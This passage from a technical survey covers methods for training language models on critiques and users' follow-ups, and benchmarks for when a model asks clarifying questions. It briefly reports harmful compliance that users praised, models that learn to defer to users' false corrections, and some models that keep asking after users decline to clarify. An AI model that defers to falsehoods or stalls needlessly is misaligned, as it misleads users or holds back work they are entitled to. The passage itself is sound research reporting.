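RLTF's second version, self-distillation, works as follows. For each prompt $x_0$, the model writes $N$ first attempts and the judge criticises them. The model then writes a second attempt $y_1$ for each, with the first attempt and its critique in the prompt. Finally, the trainer changes the probability of the second attempts as if the model had produced them without help:

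$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(r_1^i - b\right) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1^i \mid x_0)$$

Here $r_1^i$ is the reward for the second attempt and $b$ is the baseline. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts continues alongside this.

### Why the baseline comes from the first attempts

GRPO would normally set $b$ to the mean reward of the second attempts, but good critiques make that baseline nearly useless. Suppose the model writes eight second attempts and each has a 95% chance of being right. If all eight are right, the mean is 1, every $r_1^i - b$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens if all eight are wrong. With a success rate of $p$, the probability of no update is

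$$p^N + (1-p)^N = 0.95^8 + 0.05^8 \approx 0.66$$

Two thirds of the groups would therefore have no effect, even if the model still got most of its first attempts wrong. Better critiques increase this share, since they push $p$ closer to 1.

Song and colleagues instead use the mean reward of the first attempts. If two of the eight first attempts were right, $b$ is 0.25, so a correct revision has a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. When every revision is right, the updates disappear only once the first attempts are all right too, and by then the model no longer needs the critique. They also considered subtracting each first attempt's reward from that of its revision, but this would ignore cases in which both were right and would usually be noisier.

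Zhang, Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem differently with Critique-GRPO. Their method has the model revise its answers only when every first attempt has failed, then puts the first attempts and revisions into one group with a shared mean. Because the failures keep the mean below 1, a correct revision always has a positive weight. On Qwen3-8B, Critique-GRPO improved average accuracy on eight reasoning tests by about 4.5% over ordinary GRPO.

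In RLTF, the model writes its second attempts with the critique in its prompt, so an exact gradient for the unaided model would multiply each one by $\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)/\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the prompt that includes the critique. This ratio is a product over tokens and can become extreme. If each of 200 tokens is 3% less probable without the critique, the ratio is $0.97^{200} \approx 0.002$, and a few unusual responses dominate the update. Song and colleagues leave the ratio out and accept the resulting bias. In their comparisons, versions that kept the ratio were less stable, even with limits on its size. Imitating only the correct revisions, as in Scheurer and colleagues' method, also did worse, because the model learns nothing from revisions that fail.

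### RLTF compared with reward-only training

Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. In the table, the "two-turn rewards" model was given critiques during training and rewarded for both attempts, but no loss transferred what it learned to the first attempt. In the test, all models answered without a critique. Puzzle and maths results are percentages, and writing scores are out of 10.

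| Task | Untrained | Rewards only | Two-turn rewards | RLTF, self-distillation | RLTF, feedback modelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
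| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both versions of RLTF more than doubled the accuracy of reward-only training on the puzzles, but gained only two to four points in maths. Simply including critiques in the training conversations did little to improve the first attempt on most tasks, though the binary matrix puzzle was a large exception.

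The content of the critiques mattered. When the researchers replaced each one with a sentence that gave only the verdict, self-distillation did worse on both logic and maths. But the judge was about 30 times the size of the model it was criticising, so some of the improvement may be knowledge transferred from the larger model. Ordinary users rarely write criticism of that quality, and Song and colleagues expect real feedback to need filtering.

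The right answer to a puzzle is the same for everyone, but the right response to the Springfield request depends on the traveller. After a critique, the bot books Springfield, Missouri, for some travellers and Springfield, Illinois, for others, and both revisions are correct. It has no reason to ask anything, because the critique already specifies the state. Self-distillation therefore teaches the bot to guess each state in proportion to how many travellers want that state, just as copying the well-informed travel agent would.

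### Learning from raw follow-ups

RLTF needs a judge and a reward. The hindsight method of Kleine Buening and colleagues needs neither, because it learns directly from whatever the user wrote next. Its signal for the $i$-th token of a response is the log-ratio of the hindsight policy to the ordinary policy:

$$A_i = \log \frac{h(y_i)}{\pi(y_i)}$$

Here $h(y_i)$ is the token's probability given the earlier response tokens and a prompt that includes the follow-up, and $\pi(y_i)$ is the same probability without the follow-up. The trainer uses $A_i$ in place of $r - b$ in a policy-gradient update, so each token gets its own weight. Tokens that the follow-up makes less probable have a negative log-ratio, so training makes them less likely.

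In one example, a user asks for a short, friendly email and then for a formal rewrite. Informal words in the first draft, such as "Hey" and "Quick", get large negative values. If the user instead asks for the product of 27 and 4, the values are close to zero throughout the email, so a change of subject has almost no effect on the model.

The researchers trained their models on WildFeedback, a set of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that its creators had selected for signs of feedback. About 6,000 contained no follow-up. The other 14,000 provided around 50,000 interactions, each consisting of a context, a response and the user's next message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the responses, so the trained models learned from complaints about other models.

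| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

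AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a judge model to compare responses, IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. Qwen3-4B had both the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, and the clearest loss, 1.2 points on ArenaHard's hard prompts, which cover maths and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that smaller models are less reliable at interpreting follow-ups. The other three models' gains were mostly modest.

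Selecting conversations with feedback also helped. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat, its AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

Imitation did far worse on the same data. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the logged assistant responses cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2. Some of this drop came from copying models weaker than Qwen3-4B, so the results don't show how imitation compares with hindsight in general.

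The experiments don't include a reward-based method trained on the same conversations. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for agents that use tools, where the feedback includes tool outputs and the results of running code. Its method, SELF, combines hindsight training with predicting the feedback and uses no rewards. On τ-bench's shop tasks, with Qwen3-8B, SELF's success rate was 6.4 points higher than with hindsight training alone and 4.1 points higher than with GRPO using rewards. In AppWorld, a set of tasks across simulated apps, the differences were 10.7 and 3.6 points, respectively.

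By these figures, hindsight training alone did worse than rewards in both settings, by 2.3 and 7.1 points, but did better than rewards once forward prediction was added. Guo and colleagues found that the two parts improved each other, since a model that can predict feedback also makes better use of it in hindsight.

### Whether follow-ups teach a bot to ask

"No, Missouri, and on Friday" contains facts the bot could not have known. If the bot serves only this traveller, it should learn them, because "Springfield" will probably mean Missouri next time too. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their method adapts quickly to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions.

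The difficulty arises when one bot learns from everybody. The Missouri correction alone makes the bot less likely to ask, but another traveller's correction moves it back towards Illinois, and together they have a different effect from either one.

A simple case makes this easier to see. Suppose each traveller's next message names their city regardless of what the bot did, so the follow-ups don't depend on the response. Let $h_u$ be the hindsight policy for travellers of type $u$, let $w_u$ be their share of all travellers, and treat the hindsight policies as fixed. The method minimises the average reverse KL divergence:

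$$\sum_u w_u\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, h_u) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[\log \pi(y) - \sum_u w_u \log h_u(y)\Big]$$

The policy that minimises this is proportional to the geometric mean of the hindsight policies:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \prod_u h_u(y)^{w_u}$$

Now take two equally common types of traveller. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula and are not results from any experiment.

| Response | Hindsight policy, Illinois traveller | Hindsight policy, Missouri traveller | Ordinary average | Geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1 |
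| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book Illinois | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.385 |
| Book Missouri | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.385 |
| Ask which one | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The geometric mean for each booking is $\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.02} \approx 0.134$, while for asking it is 0.08. Dividing by their sum, 0.348, gives asking a probability of 0.23. This is higher than the 0.08 under each hindsight policy because each booking is almost ruled out for half of the travellers, while the question isn't ruled out for anyone. A bot that asked 10% of the time would therefore ask more after training, and one that asked 50% of the time would ask less. Fine-tuning on revisions drawn from the two hindsight policies would instead train the bot toward their ordinary average, which leaves asking at 0.08.

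The target also sensibly gives asking less probability when one meaning is much more common. If 95% of travellers mean Illinois, the probability of asking falls to about 0.09. The target is more sensitive to how much probability the hindsight policies give to asking. If they give only 0.01 to asking and 0.97 to the city the traveller meant, the target probability of asking is about 0.03 even when the two cities are equally common.

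Real follow-ups do depend on the response, which makes the log-ratio less favourable to clarifying questions. If the assistant guesses Springfield, Illinois, and is right, the traveller says thanks. If it asks "Which Springfield, and what day?", a traveller might reply "Missouri, on Friday", and the question looks unnecessary once that reply is in the prompt. Useful questions would therefore tend to get a negative log-ratio, while lucky guesses would not be criticised.

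Which effect is larger depends on how much probability the hindsight policy leaves on the question. Suppose the bot currently gives each booking a probability of 0.45 and the question 0.10, and that the log-ratio is zero when the user says thanks. A booking is right half the time. When it is wrong, its log-ratio is $\log(0.02/0.45) \approx -3.1$, so its average is about −1.6. If the hindsight policy leaves 0.08 on the question, the question's log-ratio is $\log(0.08/0.10) \approx -0.2$, which is higher than the booking's average, so the bot would ask more. If it leaves only 0.01, the question's log-ratio is −2.3 and the bot would ask less. The break-even probability is about 0.02. A capable model is very unlikely to ask for a state that is already in its prompt, so it seems quite plausible that the bot would learn to ask less.

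Training from logs adds another obstacle because, in practice, the method adjusts only the tokens in the logged response. If the logged assistants rarely asked questions, as Shaikh and colleagues found, the bot gets few direct signals about asking them. Training can then make questions more likely mainly by making bad guesses less likely.

Kleine Buening and colleagues did not measure how often their models asked clarifying questions, so their results don't test this calculation. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to control how the model interprets feedback, mainly as a safeguard against harmful users. A developer could similarly add an instruction to respond without assuming any fact that only the follow-up reveals. With that instruction, the hindsight policy for the Springfield request should favour asking a clarifying question.

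### Noisy and mistaken criticism

Users' messages are also much messier than a judge model's critiques. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every follow-up in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a log from a site where people compare chatbots. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, which was rarely positive.

Finding this feedback automatically is difficult. With the researchers' improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini detected only about 36% of the feedback in full conversations, and about 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. These errors affect any method that must sort the messages first, including selecting conversations for hindsight training.

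Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Rewarding every praised response would also reinforce those cases of harmful compliance.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints improves responses. GPT-4o-mini rewrote responses that LMSYS users had criticised, once with the complaint in its prompt and once from scratch. A reward model given the complaint scored the version written with it higher only 48% of the time, and this fell to 19% when the reward model was given just the original request. The lower figure is partly expected, because a response that meets an unstated wish is likely to score worse when the reward model isn't given that wish. It still matters, because the next person to send the same request won't have stated that wish either.

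Fine-tuning smaller models on these rewrites had mixed results. The table shows scores for models trained on 20,000 WildChat conversations. MT-Bench contains 80 short questions that people wrote for testing, while WildBench contains longer, more detailed requests from real users.

| Training data | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
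| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random responses, rewritten from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Criticised responses, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Criticised responses, rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst of any rewriting method on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than before training. WildBench scores dropped with LMSYS data too. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already state what the user wants, and that training a model to infer unspoken wishes makes it follow explicit instructions less closely. The model makes the Springfield mistake on a larger scale, because it learns to supply details that an earlier user wanted but the current one didn't request.

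Using only whether the feedback was positive or negative wasn't a reliable alternative. When the researchers trained Vicuna towards praised responses and away from criticised ones, its WildBench score fell to 24.3 with WildChat data and 21.3 with LMSYS data.

These results look less encouraging than those of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who also trained on WildChat conversations. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues' models copied entire rewritten responses, including any details that suited only one user, while the hindsight method adjusts the probability of each token separately. But the two studies also used different models, benchmarks and selections of conversations, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

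Finally, users can be wrong. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often corrections contain factual errors, and the hindsight prompt includes an instruction to use the follow-up as a guide to the answer. If the model defers to a user who insists on a false date, training makes the model less likely to give the true date. Random errors by different users may partly cancel out, but a common misconception would not. The risk is smaller when the correction is about what the user wants. A traveller knows best which Springfield they are flying to, but may be wrong about whether the airline has a direct flight there.

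## Testing a system trained to ask

A success rate on ambiguous requests doesn't show why a booking bot fails, and each kind of failure needs a different fix. The bot may book without asking, ask about the seat instead of the state, or ask about the state and then book the wrong one.

### Five measures

| What to measure | How to calculate it | A failure in the Springfield example |
| --- | --- | --- |
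| Asking when it should | Share of unclear requests that get a question | The bot books Illinois at once |
| Staying silent when it should | Share of clear requests that get a direct answer | The user typed "Springfield, Missouri, on Friday", and the bot asks which state |
| Getting the missing fact | Share of questions whose reply contains it | The bot asks "Window or aisle?" |
| Using the reply | Share of final answers that are right once the user has given the fact | The user says Missouri, and the bot books Illinois |
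| Cost | Extra turns, words or seconds per conversation | The bot asks for the state and the day in separate turns |

The first two measures should be considered together, because a bot can score perfectly on one by always asking a question and on the other by never asking. A fair test uses pairs of requests that are identical except that one leaves out a detail, like the complete and vague versions that Zhang, Bao and colleagues made for DialogGRPO.

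The fourth measure is easy to confuse with the third. If the bot asks about the seat instead of the state and then books the wrong state, it hasn't misused the reply. A tester can separate the two measures by supplying a good question and its reply, as Zhang and Choi did, so that only the final answer depends on the bot.

### Comparing policies at a given cost

Suppose a service gets 1,000 requests, of which 300 are unclear. A direct answer is right for 45% of the unclear requests and 90% of the clear ones. A question raises accuracy on unclear requests to 85% and makes no difference on clear ones. Each question costs a tenth of what a right answer is worth. (All these figures are invented.) If the bot asks about a share $a$ of the unclear requests and a share $f$ of the clear ones, its score is

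$$S = 300\,[0.85a + 0.45(1-a)] + 700 \times 0.90 - c\,(300a + 700f)$$

where $c$ is the cost of a question, here 0.1.

| Policy | Right answers | Questions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never ask | 765 | 0 | 765 |
| Always ask | 885 | 1,000 | 785 |
| Ask about 80% of unclear and 15% of clear requests | 861 | 345 | 826.5 |

The selective bot gives fewer right answers than the one that always asks, but it asks only about a third as many questions. Which bot ranks higher depends on the penalty for each question.

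| Cost of a question | Never ask | Always ask | Selective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 765 | 865 | 854.1 |
| 0.1 | 765 | 785 | 826.5 |
| 0.2 | 765 | 685 | 792 |
| 0.3 | 765 | 585 | 757.5 |

Always asking is best below a cost of about 0.04 per question, and never asking is best above about 0.28. Under the cost rule, a question about an unclear request is worth asking up to a cost of 0.40, because asking it raises accuracy by that much. The selective bot stops being worthwhile at about 0.28 because it also asks 105 useless questions.

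The mix of requests affects the scores as much as the penalty for asking does. If all 1,000 requests were unclear, always asking would score 750 and the selective policy 690. A benchmark that contains only unclear requests can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order for a service where most requests are clear.

The selective policy's score also depends heavily on the bot being right 85% of the time after a question. If that fell to 60%, the policy would score 766.5, almost the same as never asking.

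### Accuracy after the reply

According to *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026), the main weakness of current systems is low accuracy after the user replies to a clarifying question. Su and Healey fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, the financial dataset that Chen and colleagues used for ACT.

GPT-4o played the user. It gave the recorded reply if the model's question meant the same as the recorded question, and otherwise replied "irrelevant". GPT-4o also judged whether the final answer was correct. All figures in the table are percentages.

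| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks on ambiguous turns | 0.3 | 68.1 | 5.3 | 71.3 |
| Answers directly on clear turns | 99.9 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 99.1 |
| Right when it answers a clear turn directly | 31.9 | 38.0 | 23.5 | 35.7 |
| Right in the end when it asks on an ambiguous turn | 0 | 28.4 | 0 | 18.0 |
| Right overall | 25.8 | 34.0 | 18.5 | 31.1 |

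Fine-tuning quickly taught both models when to ask, and they almost never asked unnecessarily, but most of their answers after a question were still wrong. In a further experiment, Su and Healey trained Llama with one-sentence reasons for asking or answering, written by GPT-4o, and supplied such reasons during the test too. The model then asked on 95.6% of ambiguous turns but answered correctly after only 12.8% of those questions.

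It is less clear that the models misuse the reply. A model that asks the wrong question gets the reply "irrelevant" and will probably fail for that reason, as Su and Healey acknowledge. Their figure for accuracy after a question therefore combines the third and fourth measures.

The models also failed on most clear turns, where they had no user reply to misuse. About a fifth of the turns were ambiguous, so the published figures allow a rough comparison of two possible improvements. If Llama had asked a question on every ambiguous turn, and its answers after asking had stayed as accurate as they were, its overall accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points. If it had instead answered as accurately after a question as it did on clear turns, the gain would have been 1.2 points. For Qwen, the first change would have added 1.0 points and the second 2.4. By this arithmetic, the paper's claim holds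 for Qwen but not for Llama, and both models lose far more accuracy by getting clear questions wrong.

More examples of asking didn't solve the problem. When Su and Healey added one exchange written by GPT-4o to each training conversation, overall accuracy rose to 38.0% for Llama and 33.6% for Qwen, and adding up to nine raised it only slightly further. Changing the share of these exchanges that contained a clarifying question, from 10% to 90%, made little difference.

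### Scoring the whole conversation

Unlike Su and Healey, *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) penalizes systems for asking questions in its benchmark, RegretBench. Each request in the benchmark comes with a list of possible meanings and the facts that distinguish them. For example, "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" could refer to several forts in different countries.

A simulated user, played by GPT-5 Nano, has one of these meanings in mind. The model can ask up to five questions in its own words. Software matches each question to one of the distinguishing facts, and a question that matches none of them brings a penalty and no information. The score for a conversation is

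$$R = U - C - P$$

where $U$ is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise, $C$ is a charge for every token the model writes, and $P$ adds up the penalties, which also cover asking again once the meaning is clear.

Regret is the difference between this score and that of a reference planner, a program that chooses its questions from the list of distinguishing facts. Normalised regret divides this difference by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer:

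$$\frac{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{model}}}{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{immediate}}}$$

A value of 0 means the model matches the planner, 1 means it does no better than answering immediately, and anything above 1 means it does worse. The table shows four of the models that Ta and colleagues tested on factual questions.

| Model | Right meaning | Questions per request | Score | Normalised regret |
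| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.439 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about equally often, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions, and the extra questions cancelled almost all of its advantage over answering immediately. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved less than half of the gain available from asking.

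K2-Think V2's score reflects the length of its output more than the number of questions it asked. It asked about three times as many questions as Gemini, but its token charge was over 30 times as high. Like Herlihy and colleagues' word count, the token charge doesn't include the user's effort in replying.

In a second test, the simulated user wanted a particular product and the model had to find out which. Llama 4 Maverick did best of the three models, with a normalised regret of 0.99, followed by Qwen 3.5 Flash with 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast with 2.01. By this measure, none of them gained anything worthwhile by asking.

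Ta and colleagues kept only requests that are ambiguous from their wording alone, so RegretBench doesn't test whether a model avoids asking questions when a request is clear. It also treats every meaning as equally likely. The researchers removed requests with one overwhelmingly common meaning, such as a question about the footballer Neymar, but those are the requests where a model most needs to avoid asking for clarification.

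### Vague, contradictory and unwilling users

The simulated user in those tests was cooperative. Ta and colleagues made it vague or contradictory, which exposed a difference between two models. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick both scored about 0.565 with cooperative users, but with contradictory users Qwen fell to 0.400 and Maverick to 0.490. Both asked more questions, but Maverick still found the right meaning almost as often as before.

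Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested a wider range of user behaviour. They collected 1,020 ambiguous requests, each with a clarifying question. A language model then continued each conversation six times, playing a user who answers precisely, answers vaguely, changes the subject, contradicts themselves, states something false or refuses to clarify. This produced 6,120 short conversations. At each turn, the model being tested chooses whether to ask or answer.

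The benchmark counts answering as correct after a precise reply or a refusal, and asking again as correct after the other four kinds of reply. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for five of the ten models. The last row gives the calculated score for a bot that always asks.

| Model | Precise | Refusal | Vague | Off topic | Contradictory | False | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
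| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 77.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 94.8 | 96.1 | 91.9 | 93.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 14.5 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 97.4 | 83.7 | 72.4 |
| o3 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 68.1 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.6 | 72.9 | 36.5 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 57.9 |
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early. This fits the smaller Qwen model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly asked when they should have answered. Gemini asked again in about 85% of cases after the user had refused to clarify. The average score doesn't reveal this problem because four of the six kinds of user call for another question, so a bot that always asks would score higher than o3.

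The main evidence that models answer too early is that their accuracy falls steeply over the conversation, but the scoring method may cause at least part of this fall. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, went from 87.4% on the first turn to 50.6% on the second and 20.9% on the third. Its second-turn accuracy equals its first-turn accuracy multiplied by its average of 57.9% in the table above, and the same calculation works for the other nine models to within a point. This suggests that a later turn counts as correct only if the earlier ones were correct too. If so, accuracy would fall even if the models chose equally well at every turn.

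Some of the apparent over-asking may be reasonable. Luo and colleagues did not label which facts each request needs, so a user who says "Help me write a report" and precisely answers one question may still have left out other facts the model needs. The conversations are also fixed, so each model responds to a user's answer to a question it didn't ask. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model decides to ask, but not whether its question would get the missing fact.

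Luo and colleagues also built ClarifyAgent, which prompts a model to track the missing details and infer what kind of user it has. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's average from 57.9% to 88.0%. However, it chooses from the same six kinds of user that the researchers used to generate the test, an advantage it wouldn't have with the public.

### Simulated users compared with people

Simulated users are unrealistic even with difficult behaviour added, because they always reply, have a fixed goal and never leave. In the worked example, if one in five users leaves when the bot asks a question, the selective policy scores 766.8 instead of 826.5 and loses nearly all of its advantage over never asking. A test with simulated users would still give 826.5, and so might one with paid participants, like CollabLLM's.

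*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reported that direct comparisons between simulated and human users were still scarce. Two larger comparisons followed in 2026, both using τ-bench, the customer service benchmark on which Deng and colleagues tested their clarifier.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It completed more when most general-purpose models did, up to 77.8%.

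The simulators made the agent's work easier by giving more details at once, being more polite and rarely complaining. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. If a customer gives the order number, email address and date in the first message, the agent has little to ask about.

Naous and colleagues had found models fine-tuned to play users more realistic in ordinary chats, but such models did not solve the problem here. One of them, UserLM-8B, gave nearly twice as many identifying details per message as people did and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent completed fewer tasks with these models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex instructions. Telling GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in the study made some habits more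 realistic but lowered its overall similarity score on 50 tasks from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The benchmark's automatic scoring also disagreed with the participants. Of the conversations it marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% successful, and of those it marked as successes, they judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes. Participants may not always notice a wrong entry in the database, but measuring correct answers is clearly not the same as measuring user satisfaction.

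In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the shop tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With Americans, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five attempts with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Some of the gap between the simulated and human results is due to chance, because the researchers chose tasks by their results in just five runs. But the simulator was evidently a poor guide to which tasks people would find hard.

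The agent's completion rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of 115 shop tasks, the same agent completed 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap was larger between groups of human speakers, with the agent completing 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customer was also a worse stand-in for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

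Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users to see who caused the failures. When the users were people, the user caused 62.2% of the failures and the agent caused 24.5%. With simulated users, the user caused 40.0% and the agent caused 48.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to the ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance that people introduce. A well-timed question could prevent some of those failures, so tests with simulated users may understate the need for questions, even though they overstate how well people answer them.

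Neither study tested an agent trained to ask, so neither shows how much simulated users inflate the results of methods like CIGAsk. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many systems, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

### Effects on people and data from deployed agents

Tests with people need to measure more than satisfaction. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either asked clarifying questions or didn't. Some of the assistant's responses broke a requirement the user had stated. People who were asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones.

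Users were also more likely to accept a mistake in the part of the decision that the system had asked about. For example, a booking bot might ask whether a traveller wants a direct flight, then book a direct one that lands after their deadline. The question makes the traveller less likely to notice the late arrival. A tester who only collects ratings would count this greater acceptance as an improvement. Planting some errors would show whether users catch them.

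Developers can also measure how often deployed agents stop to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

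Claude, which also classified the data, attributed only 13% of the agent's stops to vague or incomplete requests. In another 35%, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, and most of the rest involved test results, passwords or permission to act.

These figures show how often the agent asked, but not whether it should have. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The interruptions provide a rough check for missed questions, since 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections. A developer could sample these and count how many contained a fact that the agent could have asked for. Unnecessary questions are harder to find, but one sign is an answer in which the user only repeats what they already said.

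### From symptoms to causes

Most faults that a test reveals have more than one possible cause in training. The checks in the last column are inferences from the experiments in this and earlier sections, not an established procedure.

| Symptom | Likely causes in training | Check that tells them apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rarely asks about unclear requests | The model never learned to recognise missing facts, or it learned from logs and single-turn ratings to answer anyway | Make it choose explicitly between asking and answering. If it now asks, the problem is habit |
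| Often asks about clear requests | The reward charged too little for questions, or the training data contained too few clear requests for the model to learn the difference | Compare pairs of requests with and without the missing fact. Similar rates of asking mean that it can't tell them apart |
| Asks, then answers wrongly | The reward paid for any question, training didn't cover answers after a reply, or the model can't do the task | Supply a good question and its reply, then put all the facts in one request. Success at the first step points to bad questions, success only at the second to misuse of the reply, and failure at both to the task itself |
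| Keeps asking after the user has replied | The reward paid for each question, or the simulated user kept volunteering new facts | Have the user say that there is nothing to add. If the model stops, it was collecting volunteered facts |
| Mentions a state or day that nobody gave | The loss included user turns, or the model copied experts or corrections that contained hidden facts | Read the wording. A request or complaint points to user turns, and a confident booking points to hidden facts |
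| Does well with simulated users and badly with people | The simulator gave away too much, or it never ignored a question | Count the unrequested facts in simulated and human replies, and the questions that people leave unanswered |
| Gets high ratings despite frequent errors | The reward came from ratings by users who overlooked mistakes, or from a judge that scored only the style of the questions | Plant errors and see who catches them, the users or the judge |
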